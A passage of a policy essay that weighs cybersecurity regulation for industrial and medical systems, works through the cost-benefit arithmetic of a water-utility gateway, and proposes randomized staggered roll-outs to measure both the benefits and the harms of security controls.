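Of the six, the Machinery Regulation comes closest to a rule about harm, because its test is whether a connection can create a hazardous situation. It also covers accidental corruption, so a manufacturer can't satisfy it with a password alone. Machines must record changes to critical software, and such a record might have shown whether an intruder or an employee changed the chemical setting at Oldsmar.

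Manufacturers covered by the Cyber Resilience Act must now report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. These reports should give researchers better data on attacks, though not on the people hurt by them. Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers attacks that conventional security misses, such as altered road signs and poisoned training data, but it requires an "appropriate" level of robustness without setting a numerical threshold.

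Schmittner, Ma and Gruber describe IEC 62443 as the usual reference for security in industrial systems. Dragos (2025), which sponsored that year's SANS survey and sells tools for complying with IEC 62443 and other rules, summarised one of the survey's lessons as "Regulation Drives Results, But Only with the Right Foundation". The effect of regulation is hard to isolate in a survey that compares regulated with unregulated sites, because regulators tend to start with power companies and other large operators, which differ from a small factory in many other ways.

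*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* gives a reason to doubt rules that prescribe particular controls. How well an organisation carries out a security measure seems to matter more than whether it has one, but an inspector can much more easily check that the measure exists. The review favours public services that help everyone carry out security measures, such as CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

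### Acting without the evidence

Supporters of these rules can argue that evidence on injuries would arrive too late, because disasters are rare and both the equipment and the attackers would change before a trial had counted enough deaths. Many controls are also cheap and easy to reverse, and an engineer can work out what a key switch blocks from how the controller works. Engineers fitted relief valves to boilers without first running a randomised trial.

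The opposing case is about what else the money and attention could do. Suppose a gateway costs a small water utility $2,000 a year and prevents an intrusion that would otherwise happen once in 20 years. Suppose also that one such intrusion in 10,000 kills somebody. If preventing a death is worth $13 million, roughly the figure that US transport officials use, the gateway's benefit to life is

0.05 × 0.0001 × $13 million = $65 a year.

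Spending the same $2,000 on a better chlorine alarm might save more lives, since the alarm would also work when nobody is attacking. Preventing repairs and lost service could still justify the gateway on financial grounds.

If the rare fatal intrusion kills 100 people instead of one, the benefit rises to $6,500 a year, more than three times the cost. The disagreement is therefore largely about disasters that have not happened, and counting past injuries cannot settle it.

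Small utilities have successfully made the argument about cost. In March 2023 the EPA told American states to include cybersecurity when they inspect water systems. Three states and two water industry associations sued, partly over the burden on small systems, and the EPA withdrew the requirement that October.

The case for acting now is strongest for controls that cost little and do not slow anyone down in an emergency, such as disconnecting an unused modem. It is much weaker for bedside logins that time out, because they could harm patients often and a trial could first measure the delays they cause.

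### A study that could decide

A staggered roll-out could test a gateway at water utilities without denying it to any of them. Installers can't reach every site at once, so researchers would draw lots to decide the order. During the roll-out, they could compare utilities that already had the gateway with those still waiting.

With 1,000 utilities and an even roll-out over two years, the study would cover about 1,000 utility-years with the gateway and 1,000 without. If intruders get into an unprotected utility once in 20 years and the gateway halves that rate, about 940 utility-years in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Attacks come in campaigns, as in July 2026, so the study should be larger than that. The random roll-out order would still allow a fair comparison within each campaign.

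The study should test for harm just as thoroughly. Researchers could measure how long operators take to reach a controller after an alarm. If that normally takes 40 minutes, with a standard deviation of 30, about 565 alarms in each group would be enough to detect a five-minute delay. More alarms would be needed if response times vary a lot between utilities. Researchers should also record injuries, boil-water notices and lost pressure, even if these are too rare or too variable to show an effect.

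Engineers could then put the measured intrusion rates and operator delays into the formula for net effect, but they would still have to estimate how often an intrusion leads to an injury.

The researchers could check whether attackers move to the utilities still waiting for gateways by protecting a quarter of the utilities in some regions and three-quarters in others. If unprotected utilities had more intrusions in the regions where most utilities were protected, attackers were probably moving. The researchers would also have to keep the installation schedule secret, because it would show which sites were unprotected.

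Hospitals could test manual operation sooner, because they already switch off their record systems for planned maintenance. A hospital group could train staff to work on paper, one hospital at a time in random order, and measure how long urgent blood results take during each planned outage. Delays would probably be shorter during a planned overnight outage than during a ransomware attack that lasts for weeks, but the group would learn whether the training helped without waiting for an attack.
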